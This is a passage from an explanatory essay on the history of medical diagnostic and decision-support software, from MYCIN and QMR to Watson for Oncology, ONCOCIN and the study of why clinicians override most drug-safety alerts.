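Miller and Masarie argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that early developers had been too ambitious about what a diagnostic program should do, and that this had contributed to the programs' poor acceptance. In the Greek Oracle model, the physician hands over the case, answers the program's questions and waits for its conclusion. INTERNIST-1 and MYCIN both worked this way. Shortliffe, who created MYCIN, accepted the criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), writing that the model made poor use of physicians' skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over the consultation.

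Miller and his colleagues also realised that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. A doctor may have worked out most of the answer and be stuck on one point, such as which diseases resemble gout or which test to order next. A program that has to work through the whole case makes that doctor spend an hour to get one fact. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, called the alternative a "catalyst", a set of tools for whichever step is holding the user up.

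Miller, Masarie and Myers built those tools into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on an ordinary personal computer and returned most results within seconds to a few minutes. It accepted abbreviations, so a doctor could type "PAI ABD RUQ" for pain in the upper right of the abdomen. At its simplest, QMR was an electronic textbook in which a doctor could look up the most common findings in a disease, or the diseases that predispose a patient to a heart attack.

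At the next level, QMR combined a few findings. For a patient with a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia, it listed 135 possible explanations, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. QMR could still run a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's.

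QMR's list of 135 diseases left much of the diagnosis to the doctor. The 1987 review had already noted that lists generated from INTERNIST-1's data were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, although they could serve as a checklist against oversights. Even this modest use addressed Myers's original complaint that busy doctors often failed to consider the right disease. QMR also kept some of INTERNIST-1's weaknesses along with its disease profiles. Myers acknowledged that QMR still had no satisfactory way to handle time.

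### Four programs and 105 patients

By the early 1990s QMR had several competitors. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared it with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case in the vocabulary that each program's developer supplied, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also wrote their own lists.

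No program scored best on every measure. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and the programs suggested, on average, fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), the journal's editorial on the study, gave the programs a grade of C in its full title.

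More encouragingly, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. A hurried doctor might have gained more than these experts, who had time to think. But users had to pick out the relevant diagnoses from the irrelevant ones. The doctors who would gain most from a reminder may well be the least able to do this, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could.

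The comparison tested the programs on their own, which was fair to a program meant to give the diagnosis itself but less fair to QMR, which was designed to rely on the doctor's judgement. Miller argued that evaluators should therefore test the doctor and the program together, and Friedman (1999) later reported a trial of that kind with QMR and Iliad. The 1994 figures still show how much sorting the programs left to their users, but they do not explain why some programs lasted. DXplain's results were as lukewarm as QMR's, yet it survived as an online service and now has more than 2,680 disease profiles, according to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*.

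### How QMR ended

Research agencies pay for new ideas but are reluctant to pay for upkeep. Miller writes that a mature program must find a hospital or university willing to support it, charge modest maintenance fees as open-source software, or become a commercial product. In 1990 Masarie left the university to found a company that marketed QMR, and First Databank bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

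Miller hypothesizes that First Databank's customers received too little training. He bases this on tutorials that the Pittsburgh team had given at meetings of the American College of Physicians before the sale. Doctors arrived expecting functions that QMR lacked, and they were unaware of many of its actual functions. A one-hour lecture and demonstration did not help, even when the doctors were highly capable. Those who became contented long-term users had sat at the keyboard and worked on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them. The team gave free copies of the program to physicians who registered for a course of three half-days.

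The tutorials are good evidence that QMR was hard to learn but weaker evidence about why it stopped selling. Miller does not support the hypothesis with figures on sales or on customers who gave up. The explanation is also convenient for a developer, because it attributes the failure to how a company taught the program rather than to the program itself. Even a well-trained customer would have had long lists to sort through. Most doctors also see difficult diagnoses infrequently, so many would have had little chance to practise what they had learned.

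QMR's history also suggests that the Greek Oracle criticism does not fully explain why these programs fell out of use. QMR ran on an office computer, answered in seconds and left the doctor in charge, so it should have succeeded if the main obstacle had been programs that took over the whole case and kept the doctor waiting. Unlike MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, it reached paying customers, but it did not keep enough of them. Two obstacles remained, because doctors still had to describe the patient to the program by hand and decide that a case was puzzling enough to be worth the trouble.

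### Watson for Oncology

IBM met some of the same difficulties two decades later, despite having far more money. In 2012 it began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to adapt Watson, the computer system that had beaten two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. IBM promised that doctors anywhere could draw on the centre's expertise and on more research than any person could read. The product, Watson for Oncology, sorted a cancer patient's possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Much of its advice came from Sloan Kettering's specialists, who taught it their own preferences, rather as Stanford's specialists had supplied MYCIN's rules.

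Hospitals had very different experiences with Watson. At Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, Watson listed the treatment that a panel of cancer specialists chose as recommended or worth considering in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had abandoned the product after its doctors agreed with Watson only about a third of the time. Doctors in other countries complained to STAT that the advice suited American patients and practice. But agreement is a poor measure of value, because a hospital learns little from software its doctors nearly always agree with and will not trust software they usually disagree with.

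In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, the problem was partly that the program had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. The program also relied on knowledge about treatments, which is the hardest kind to keep current. Miller had pointed out in 2010 that the best treatments for a disease change every few years, and that a store of them for all of internal medicine would take much more work to maintain than a store of findings. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health division's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

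## Which early systems stayed in use, and what set them apart?

Articles on diagnostic software often open with a disclaimer that, despite many years and millions of dollars of research, no such system is in widespread use. Miller objected in 1994 that this overlooked the many simple systems that had become ubiquitous. The introduction to *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* still included a version of the disclaimer in 2021.

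MYCIN, INTERNIST-1, QMR and DXplain each advised a doctor on a whole case, and most of the early software that lasted did something more modest. William Hersh, who teaches medical informatics in Oregon, gives a typical account of why these four programs were never widely adopted. He writes that they were slow and difficult to use and offered a single likely diagnosis, which was not really what clinicians needed. Some of this is right, although QMR and DXplain gave ranked lists.

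### Reminders in an Indianapolis clinic

Clement McDonald of the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis built a program that looked for things doctors had overlooked. Since 1973, the clinic where he worked had kept an electronic record that included most test results and the drugs most of its outpatients took. The computer compared each patient's record with rules written by physicians and printed a list of matters that needed attention. McDonald (1980) explains in *Physician response to computer reminders* that this "surveillance" report accompanied the patient's visit form and a summary of the medical history. Doctors did not have to find a terminal or type anything to get it.

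*Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976) describes a trial in which nine physicians worked for one period with computer reminders and for another without them. The reminders were based on 390 rules, mostly about conditions that drugs treat or cause, and might suggest checking a symptom, ordering a test or changing a treatment. The physicians responded to 51% of 327 events covered by the rules when they had reminders, compared with 22% of 385 when they did not.

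McDonald attributed many of the errors to "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than to faults that training could correct. Two results support him. Physicians in their third year after medical school did not do significantly better than those in their first. Whether physicians had the reminders in the first period or the second also made no significant difference. If they had merely lacked knowledge, those who had the reminders first should have learned from them and done better after losing them. With only nine physicians, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect of experience or of the order of the periods.

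The program succeeded only partly, since physicians did not respond to about half the events it flagged. In a diabetes clinic studied in *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* (McDonald, 1976), clinicians responded to 36% of events in which a test was overdue. Both trials measured what doctors did, not whether patients became healthier. A later commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, suggests that physicians accepted the computer easily because it reminded them rather than acting as a consultant. Some still wrote strong rejoinders on the printed reports, and McDonald thought that they disagreed fundamentally with the program's definition of good practice. Such disagreements multiplied once hospitals installed thousands of alerts.

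### An antibiotic adviser that already had the data

The HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City collected results from the laboratory, the pharmacy and other departments in a single patient record. Each new result could trigger rules that checked it against the rest of the record. In 1984, Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, listed decision support inside hospital information systems among recent attempts to get physicians to use computer programs. They concluded from these attempts that physicians will accept computers if the benefits outweigh the trouble of learning to use them and fitting them into the working day.

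HELP eventually did what Stanford had intended MYCIN to do. In 1998 Evans and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a HELP program that used the test results, allergies and kidney function in a patient's record to recommend antibiotics and related drugs in a 12-bed intensive care unit. The researchers compared 545 patients admitted during the program's year of use with 1,136 admitted over the previous two years. Orders for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy fell from about 13 to 6 per 100 patients. Mismatches between the drug and the organism's known sensitivities fell from about 18 to 2 per 100.

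The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes in the unit may have contributed to the results. It is still strong evidence that doctors can be willing to take a computer's advice on antibiotics, as those in Salt Lake City did when they did not have to spend half an hour entering facts the hospital already had.

### Programs that interpreted a single test

The MYCIN group also succeeded with a program that interpreted lung-function tests. The group removed MYCIN's knowledge of infections and kept the software that applied the rules, calling it EMYCIN. Stanford researchers and lung specialists at a San Francisco hospital used EMYCIN to build PUFF. A patient breathed into an instrument, PUFF interpreted the measured volumes and flows, and a specialist checked and signed the draft report. In 1983, Aikins and colleagues wrote that specialists accepted about 85% of the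 drafts unchanged. The laboratory ran a rewritten version on its own small computer.

PUFF drafted the written interpretation that the laboratory already had to send the referring doctor for every test, and correcting a draft was quicker than writing one. The referring doctor did not have to decide to consult a computer, because the interpretation came with the test.

Programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, had the same advantage and spread much further. Manufacturers built them into the recording machines, so a suggested reading now comes out with the tracing. They became standard equipment despite being less accurate than cardiologists. In 1991 Willems and colleagues tested nine such programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases with independently established diagnoses. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly and the typical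 cardiologist 76.3%. MYCIN had gone unused even though it matched Stanford's specialists.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds, and DXplain in Boston

The surgeon Tim de Dombal's program at the University of Leeds is harder to classify. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates it to 1971. It helped doctors diagnose sudden abdominal pain, and it relied on statistics from past patients instead of experts' rules like MYCIN's.

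The calculation used Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of each diagnosis as findings come in. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of patients have appendicitis and 75% have pain that will settle by itself. Pain that has moved to the lower right occurs in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. For a patient with that finding, the probability of appendicitis is

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.67.

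If the patient's abdominal muscles also tense when touched, which happens in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, the probability rises to 0.875. This calculation assumes the two findings are independent within each group. They seldom are, so the program could become overconfident, much as INTERNIST-1 did when it counted related evidence twice.

De Dombal and colleagues reported in 1972 that the program diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Adams and colleagues' 1986 multi-hospital trial is more informative because it measured what happened when doctors had the program's help. It covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Doctors used the program in 75.1% of possible cases. Their initial diagnoses were correct 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among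 patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

The program may not explain all of the improvement. It needed a standard set of findings for each patient, and collecting them may have made junior doctors question and examine people more carefully. The trial also compared two periods, so doctors may have improved for other reasons. But the trial does show that doctors will enter data by hand for a computer, at least during an organised trial and for a common emergency that often worries them. Even so, the program never became standard in British hospitals. It was difficult to move because its statistics came from particular patients. Shortliffe and Clancey mention de Dombal's own work on how patient populations differ from place to place.

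DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, lasted even though it had most of the features that supposedly doomed QMR. It covered a wide range of diseases, required doctors to type in the findings, and returned a list of possible diagnoses for them to sort through. Doctors could reach it over a telephone network from 1987 and later through the web. The hospital's computing laboratory maintained it and licensed it to other hospitals and medical schools. Its survival shows that the hospital was willing to keep it running, but does not show how many doctors consulted it about their patients.

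### ONCOCIN, the MYCIN group's second attempt

After MYCIN, Shortliffe and his colleagues built ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in research studies. They chose this problem largely for practical reasons. Each study had a written protocol specifying the drugs and how to adjust the doses when, for example, the patient's white-cell count fell. The rules were too complicated for doctors to remember reliably, and much of the knowledge the program needed was already written down. Doctors also had to fill out a form called a flow sheet at every visit, so the developers could fit the computer into an existing routine.

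Work on ONCOCIN began in July 1979 with a study of how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the programmers showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience and revised them until everybody was satisfied. In May 1981, eight doctors training in cancer medicine began using ONCOCIN three mornings a week for patients with lymphoma.

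A visit went roughly as follows:

1. In the morning the computer printed a summary of the patient's diagnosis, expected drugs and recent abnormal results, and staff attached it to the chart.
2. After examining the patient, the doctor went to a terminal that displayed the familiar flow sheet and filled it in with a 21-key pad, whose numbers followed the layout of a push-button telephone.
3. While the doctor typed, a second program worked out the treatment, so the advice was usually ready when the form was complete.
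4. The doctor accepted or changed the recommended doses and tests.
5. One printer produced a progress note to sign, and another, at the front desk, printed the tests to order and the date of the next visit.

Entering the data took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced a handwritten form. Thirty minutes of training was enough. Doctors could enter items in any order, whereas with MYCIN they would have had to wait for each question. They could also leave most items blank, except for the two blood counts and the recent radiation treatment, which the doses depended on.

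Use in the clinic still exposed mistakes that the mock-ups had not. ONCOCIN at first annoyed doctors by interrupting them to ask for facts that were not on the flow sheet, so the team moved those questions later in the form and made them optional. The program also required doctors to justify even slight dose changes, perhaps made to suit the size of a pill, until the team's cancer specialists set ranges within which a change needed no explanation. At the doctors' suggestion, the team added the printed progress note, which saved doctors from dictating one and immediately made the program more attractive to them.

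ONCOCIN at first ran for only part of the week, so the computer records of some lymphoma patients who came on other days fell out of date and doctors could not rely on them. The team extended the hours to cover every visit by a patient in the system. ONCOCIN also depended on a data manager, who trained the doctors, kept the records current and was on hand whenever the program was running. A hospital that wanted ONCOCIN would have needed to employ a data manager as well as buy a computer.

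### How ONCOCIN ended

ONCOCIN did not become fully part of the clinic within a few years, although its developers had expected it to. In 1984 they described it as still "an exception to the daily routine", because it covered so few patients and protocols. They withdrew the first version in 1985 and installed a second in mid-1986, on Xerox workstations with graphical screens. SUMEX (1988), an annual report from the Stanford computing resource behind the project, describes the second version as a completely different program. One clinician, Andrew Zelenetz, was mainly responsible for making sure it met its goals in the clinic. In 1988, more doctors were being trained on a stable release.

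According to SUMEX's *Annual Report* (1989), the researchers had spent most of their effort over the previous two years on understanding the limits of the clinic version and extending its methods to other fields of medicine. They had also made upkeep easier with OPAL, a tool that let cancer specialists enter protocols by filling in forms and drawing flow charts. A new colon-cancer protocol was ready for a limited consultation after about four hours. But no faster or cheaper models of the Xerox workstations were planned, and moving to another machine meant rewriting the screens from scratch. The team's plans for the following year included more accessible hardware and several research projects, but not a wider service for Stanford's patients.

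ONCOCIN was in a working clinic for most of the period from 1981 to 1989, whereas MYCIN never entered one. Nothing in the project's reports suggests that doctors forced its removal. However, the team wrote those reports for a research funder and, while seeking further grants, had little reason to dwell on weak demand. The reports also give no running count of consultations.

ONCOCIN probably faded for the simpler reason that its funders wanted research and no hospital department had taken over the running costs. Before 1986 it had a federal research grant, and afterwards SUMEX supported its core work under a larger one. A separate grant of $380,123 from the National Library of Medicine ran until March 1990. These grants all paid for new methods, not for running a clinic service with the same protocols and a full-time data manager.

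### Survivors and casualties compared

| System | What became of it | Patient data already in the computer? | Narrow task? | Extra work for the clinician | Who paid for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenstrief reminders | Long routine use | Yes | Yes, rule by rule | Reading a printed sheet | Research institute and its clinic |
| HELP | Long routine use | Yes | Yes, rule by rule | Reading messages | Hospital |
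| PUFF | Routine use in its laboratory | Yes | Yes | Less than before | Hospital laboratory |
| Electrocardiogram programs | Standard equipment | Yes | Yes | Checking a printed reading | Manufacturers, from sales |
| DXplain | Still online | No | No | Typing the findings | Hospital, with licence fees |
| Leeds program | Used in several hospitals, never standard | No | Yes | Collecting and entering findings | Mainly research funds |
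| ONCOCIN | Limited clinic use in the 1980s | Partly | Yes | 5–7 minutes, replacing a paper form | Research grants |
| MYCIN | Never installed | No | Yes | Up to 30–60 minutes | Research grants |
| INTERNIST-1 | Never in ordinary practice | No | No | 60–90 minutes | Research grants |
| QMR | Sold, then withdrawn | No | No | Typing the findings | Company, from sales |

The supply of data best distinguishes the systems that stayed in use from those that didn't. The four most firmly established systems all drew on measurements or records already in a computer, while none of the shelved systems could rely entirely on such data. A narrow task is a weaker explanation, since MYCIN, ONCOCIN and the Leeds program also had narrow tasks. The amount of extra work for doctors matters, but Adams and colleagues found that they would do a fair amount of it.

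A table like this is easy to make in hindsight, because anyone who knows how ten systems ended can find some feature that the survivors share. The cases also aren't independent. MYCIN, PUFF and ONCOCIN shared people and ideas, and QMR used INTERNIST-1's disease profiles. The last column is especially suspect because hospitals pay to maintain software they find useful, so a paying owner may be a result of success as well as a cause.

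A fairer test uses criteria written before the outcome was known. In 1984 Shortliffe and Clancey recommended choosing a problem where doctors demonstrably need help, where they recognise that need, and where much of the knowledge is already formal and available. ONCOCIN fitted this advice about as well as any program could, partly because the same group had designed it, but it did not last. McDonald's reminders succeeded without meeting the second condition. His physicians could not have recognised a need for help with things they had overlooked, but they received the printed report without asking for it. Recognising the need seems to matter mainly when doctors have to request the advice.

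Comparisons between similar systems also suggest that programs were more likely to enter routine use when their data was readily available. PUFF and MYCIN used the same kind of rules and much of the same machinery, but PUFF received its data from an instrument and MYCIN from a doctor at a keyboard. HELP's adviser and MYCIN both recommended antibiotics, and again the one with ready data entered routine use. The second comparison is weaker because nearly twenty years separate the two systems, and doctors had become used to computers in the meantime. Still, neither comparison depends on the vague idea that doctors resist advice.

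ONCOCIN and HELP both fitted into a clinician's routine, so the supply of data explains less of the difference between them. HELP belonged to a hospital that relied on it for ordinary work, while ONCOCIN belonged to a research group that was free to move on. DXplain lasted a long time without an automatic supply of data, which also suggests that having an owner matters. The evidence about ownership comes from fewer cases, however, and it is uncertain whether owners kept systems in use or systems that stayed in use kept their owners.

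The work ONCOCIN did has since become ordinary. Australian clinicians can look up cancer protocols on the eviQ website, which had 16,037 registered users by December 2011 (Langton, Pesa and colleagues, 2013, *Uptake of a web-based oncology protocol system*). City of Hope, a US cancer centre with hospitals and clinics in several states, builds its protocols into the software doctors use to order chemotherapy. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* calls such support a "foundational expectation" of good cancer care. Yet there was still no established way to budget for the people who maintain it, and City of Hope's executives had to ask for a business case to learn what keeping the protocols up to date would require.

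## Why do clinicians override most alerts?

The physicians in McDonald's Indianapolis study responded to about half of the events that his printed reminders flagged. Clinicians who order drugs through a computer typically act on a much smaller share of its warnings, often about one in ten. This is probably partly because an order-entry system usually checks each prescription against a general database of thousands of possible problems, far more than McDonald's rules covered, and few of them matter for the particular patient.

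### From drug database to pop-up window

The people who decide what an alert covers usually work outside the hospital. One large US teaching hospital takes its alert rules from First Databank, the company that once sold QMR, according to *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018). The Netherlands has a single national drug database. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes how it produced alerts at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, where she was a project leader for order entry. An alert there might arise like this:

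1. The database's editors record that ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, interact with diuretics, which make the body shed water. They grade the seriousness of the interaction on a scale from A to F and write a standard warning.
2. A doctor orders a diuretic for a patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor.
3. The software compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and finds the pair in the database. It also checks for excessive doses and duplicate orders.
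4. A window interrupts the doctor. It names the drugs and their doses, explains the risk and recommends what to do.
5. The doctor cancels or changes the order, or overrides the alert and carries on.

This alert is false. Blood pressure can fall sharply when a patient who already takes a diuretic starts an ACE inhibitor, but the reverse order is not a concern. The Dutch database recorded which order was risky, but the hospital's software could not use that information. Doctors overrode this alert 281 times in an average month, more than any other interaction alert. The software also warned doctors that certain drugs should be taken hours apart, even when they had already scheduled the right gap.

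Errors in a patient's record cause other false alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* describes an allergy entry for heparin, a blood thinner, that also covered the salt water in the heparin product, so the software raised an allergy alert when a doctor ordered potassium in salt water. In another case, somebody recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which set off an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Doctors in this hospital's intensive care units gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding 48 allergy alerts. The patient's allergy list was amended in only one of those cases, so the other alerts could recur with the next order.

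*Development and pilot testing of PHARAO* describes Sfinx, a drug interaction database built into most Swedish and Finnish electronic health records. Its developers tried from the start to include few drug pairs to limit alert fatigue, but it still contains more than 20,000 pairs drawn from 1,427 substances, or about 2% of possible pairs. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs, and would trigger about one alert on average if doctors picked drugs at random. An eleventh drug would add ten more pairs to check.

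Companies also have a legal reason to include too many warnings. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Interaction Information* says most systems contain interactions of questionable importance partly because of potential liability. A patient harmed after the software gave no warning might sue the company that left it out, but anyone who loses a few seconds to an unnecessary warning is unlikely to sue. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that says concern about liability makes developers reluctant to remove alerts.

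This caution takes up clinicians' time and perhaps exposes them to some legal risk, since an override can leave a record that the doctor saw the warning and carried on. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) warn in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that excessive drug interaction alerts could increase providers' liability without making patients safer. A hospital can switch some alerts off, but it then has to answer for any danger they would have caught.

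### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alerts if dangerous orders are rare. A check's sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe orders that it doesn't flag. Suppose clinicians enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and the check has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
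|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The check catches 9 of the 10 dangerous orders, but it also flags 99 of the 990 safe ones. Its positive predictive value is 9 / 108, or 8.3%, so a clinician sees eleven false alerts for every real one.

Raising the check's specificity would improve its positive predictive value far more than raising its sensitivity. If the check caught all 10 dangerous orders, its positive predictive value would rise only to 10 / 109, or 9.2%. At 99% specificity, it would flag about 10 safe orders instead of 99, and about 48% of its alerts would be correct.

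A company that fears missing a danger tends to add rules that raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity. Suppose sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 80%. The check then produces about 208 alerts per 1,000 orders, nearly twice as many as before, but catches on average less than one more dangerous order. Its positive predictive value drops to 4.8%.

These figures are invented, but real figures from an emergency department are similar. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports 39,286 alerts for 374,133 drug orders, a rate of 10.5%. Of the 382 alerts the researchers reviewed, only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole department was probably higher.

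*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (Weingart, Toth and colleagues, 2003), an earlier study, found a much higher share of appropriate alerts. In a sample of 189 alerts from five primary care practices in Boston, physician reviewers judged only 36.5% inappropriate. The gap between the two studies may partly reflect different standards. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the early research, distinguishes an appropriate alert, which is correct and current for the patient, from a useful one. An appropriate alert may not be useful if the doctor has already weighed the risk.

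### When it makes sense to dismiss an alert unread

Whether a busy clinician should read an alert depends on how likely it is to change what the clinician does. Suppose each of the 108 alerts in the example takes 15 seconds to read, so that reading them all takes 27 minutes. If the clinician would otherwise have missed all nine dangers, finding each one takes three minutes, which is surely worth it. But if the clinician already knew about eight of them and had planned for them, 27 minutes of reading turns up only one new danger, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is worth reading.

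Many alerts are easy to recognise, so clinicians do not have to treat them all alike. In Rotterdam, 20 drug interactions accounted for 76% of the interaction alerts that doctors overrode. A doctor who has seen the warning about ACE inhibitors and diuretics dozens of times loses little by closing the window as soon as the two names appear.

Overriding an alert can also be reasonable when the prescription is a renewal. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, the doctor has better evidence about that patient than the database provides. Weingart and his colleagues found that the odds of an override were about 18 times as high for a renewal as for a new prescription, although the sample was small and the plausible range was 6 to 56. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and colleagues, 2009) found the same tendency in 233,537 alerts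 from three US states. The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. Overriding alerts on renewals is usually sensible, but a patient's kidneys can fail gradually, so a combination that was safe last year may not be safe now.

Dismissing every alert unread is much harder to defend. In the invented example, it would save 27 minutes but miss all nine flagged dangers. PSNet mentions a hospitalised teenager who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". That advice may have been right for nearly every alert the colleagues had seen, but it failed because they treated it as a rule for all alerts.

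Most clinicians do not seem to follow such a rule. At one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 90% of alerts overall but only 27% of those about serious overdoses.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

The 2006 review found 17 papers on the subject, nine of which gave figures. Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, excluding those about serious overdoses. The range is wide partly because the systems covered different dangers and graded them differently. In the Boston practices Weingart studied, doctors overrode 91.2% of drug-allergy alerts and 89.4% of alerts about high-severity interactions.

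Later studies took place in varied settings. In 2018 Nanji and colleagues reported on three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers only the interactions that a teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Two other studies concern drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. The trade news site EHRIntelligence reported one from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes the other.

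| Study | Alerts | Share that clinicians overrode | Reviewers' opinion of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | Interactions, outpatients | 90.8% | Not assessed |
| Isaac and colleagues | Allergies, outpatients | 77.0% | Not assessed |
| Nanji and colleagues | Allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, inpatients | 73.3% | About 60% appropriate |
| Bell and colleagues | 199 alerts, cardiology inpatients | 69% | Not assessed |
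| *Overall performance* | Very severe interactions, teaching hospital | 88.2% | Pharmacists advised a change after 3.2% of those they reviewed |
| EHRIntelligence | Dose changes for poor kidney function, inpatients | 100% | 90.5% appropriate |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior* | Kidney-related, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% of a sample appropriate |

Override rates have also remained high for 20 years, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

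Nanji and colleagues' results are less reassuring than the invented example. If clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts and were wrong in 40% of those cases, they wrongly dismissed about 29 of every 100 alerts. Reviewers approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts, but only 2.2% of overrides when the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

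In the two studies of kidney alerts, the clinicians who overrode a larger share of alerts appear to have made better decisions. At Brigham and Women's, clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that suggested a different dose. The researchers thought only 12.5% of the alerts were appropriate and approved nine out of ten overrides. The outpatient doctors overrode a smaller share of their alerts, but reviewers approved fewer than a third of the overrides they sampled.

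How many overrides seem justified depends largely on what reviewers count as appropriate. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts*, a pharmacist and a research assistant read the patients' records and generally judged an override inappropriate if the alert was accurate and relevant and overriding it could have harmed the patient. For drug interactions, they counted any risk of harm, however rare. By this strict standard, all 15 interaction overrides they examined were inappropriate, even though the patients were in intensive care, where staff would have been watching them closely.

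The pharmacists in *Overall performance* considered whether they would advise the doctor to do something different, which is a more practical question. They seldom advised a change. Nearly half of that hospital's very severe alerts were for one combination, two kinds of blood thinner, and the software produced false alerts partly because it looked for interacting drugs over too long a period. Weingart's reviewers also agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert.

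### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Bad alerts explain many overrides, but clinicians also dismiss alerts that deserve attention. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, for which researchers have proposed two mechanisms. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental energy to sort. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to seeing it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if its clinicians are overloaded, but it might do better to change how old alerts look if they are desensitized.

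*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both ideas with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

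If overload caused the overrides, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians with more work, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit, or more repeats. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

The results for reminders supported part of the overload theory. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. Acceptance of drug alerts also fell as the share of repeats rose, but the pattern was weaker and not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Acceptance of drug alerts was so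 close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

If acceptance falls by 30% with each additional reminder, then beyond a certain point adding a reminder would reduce the total number that a clinician acts on, as well as the percentage. Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five to 9.8%, or 0.49.

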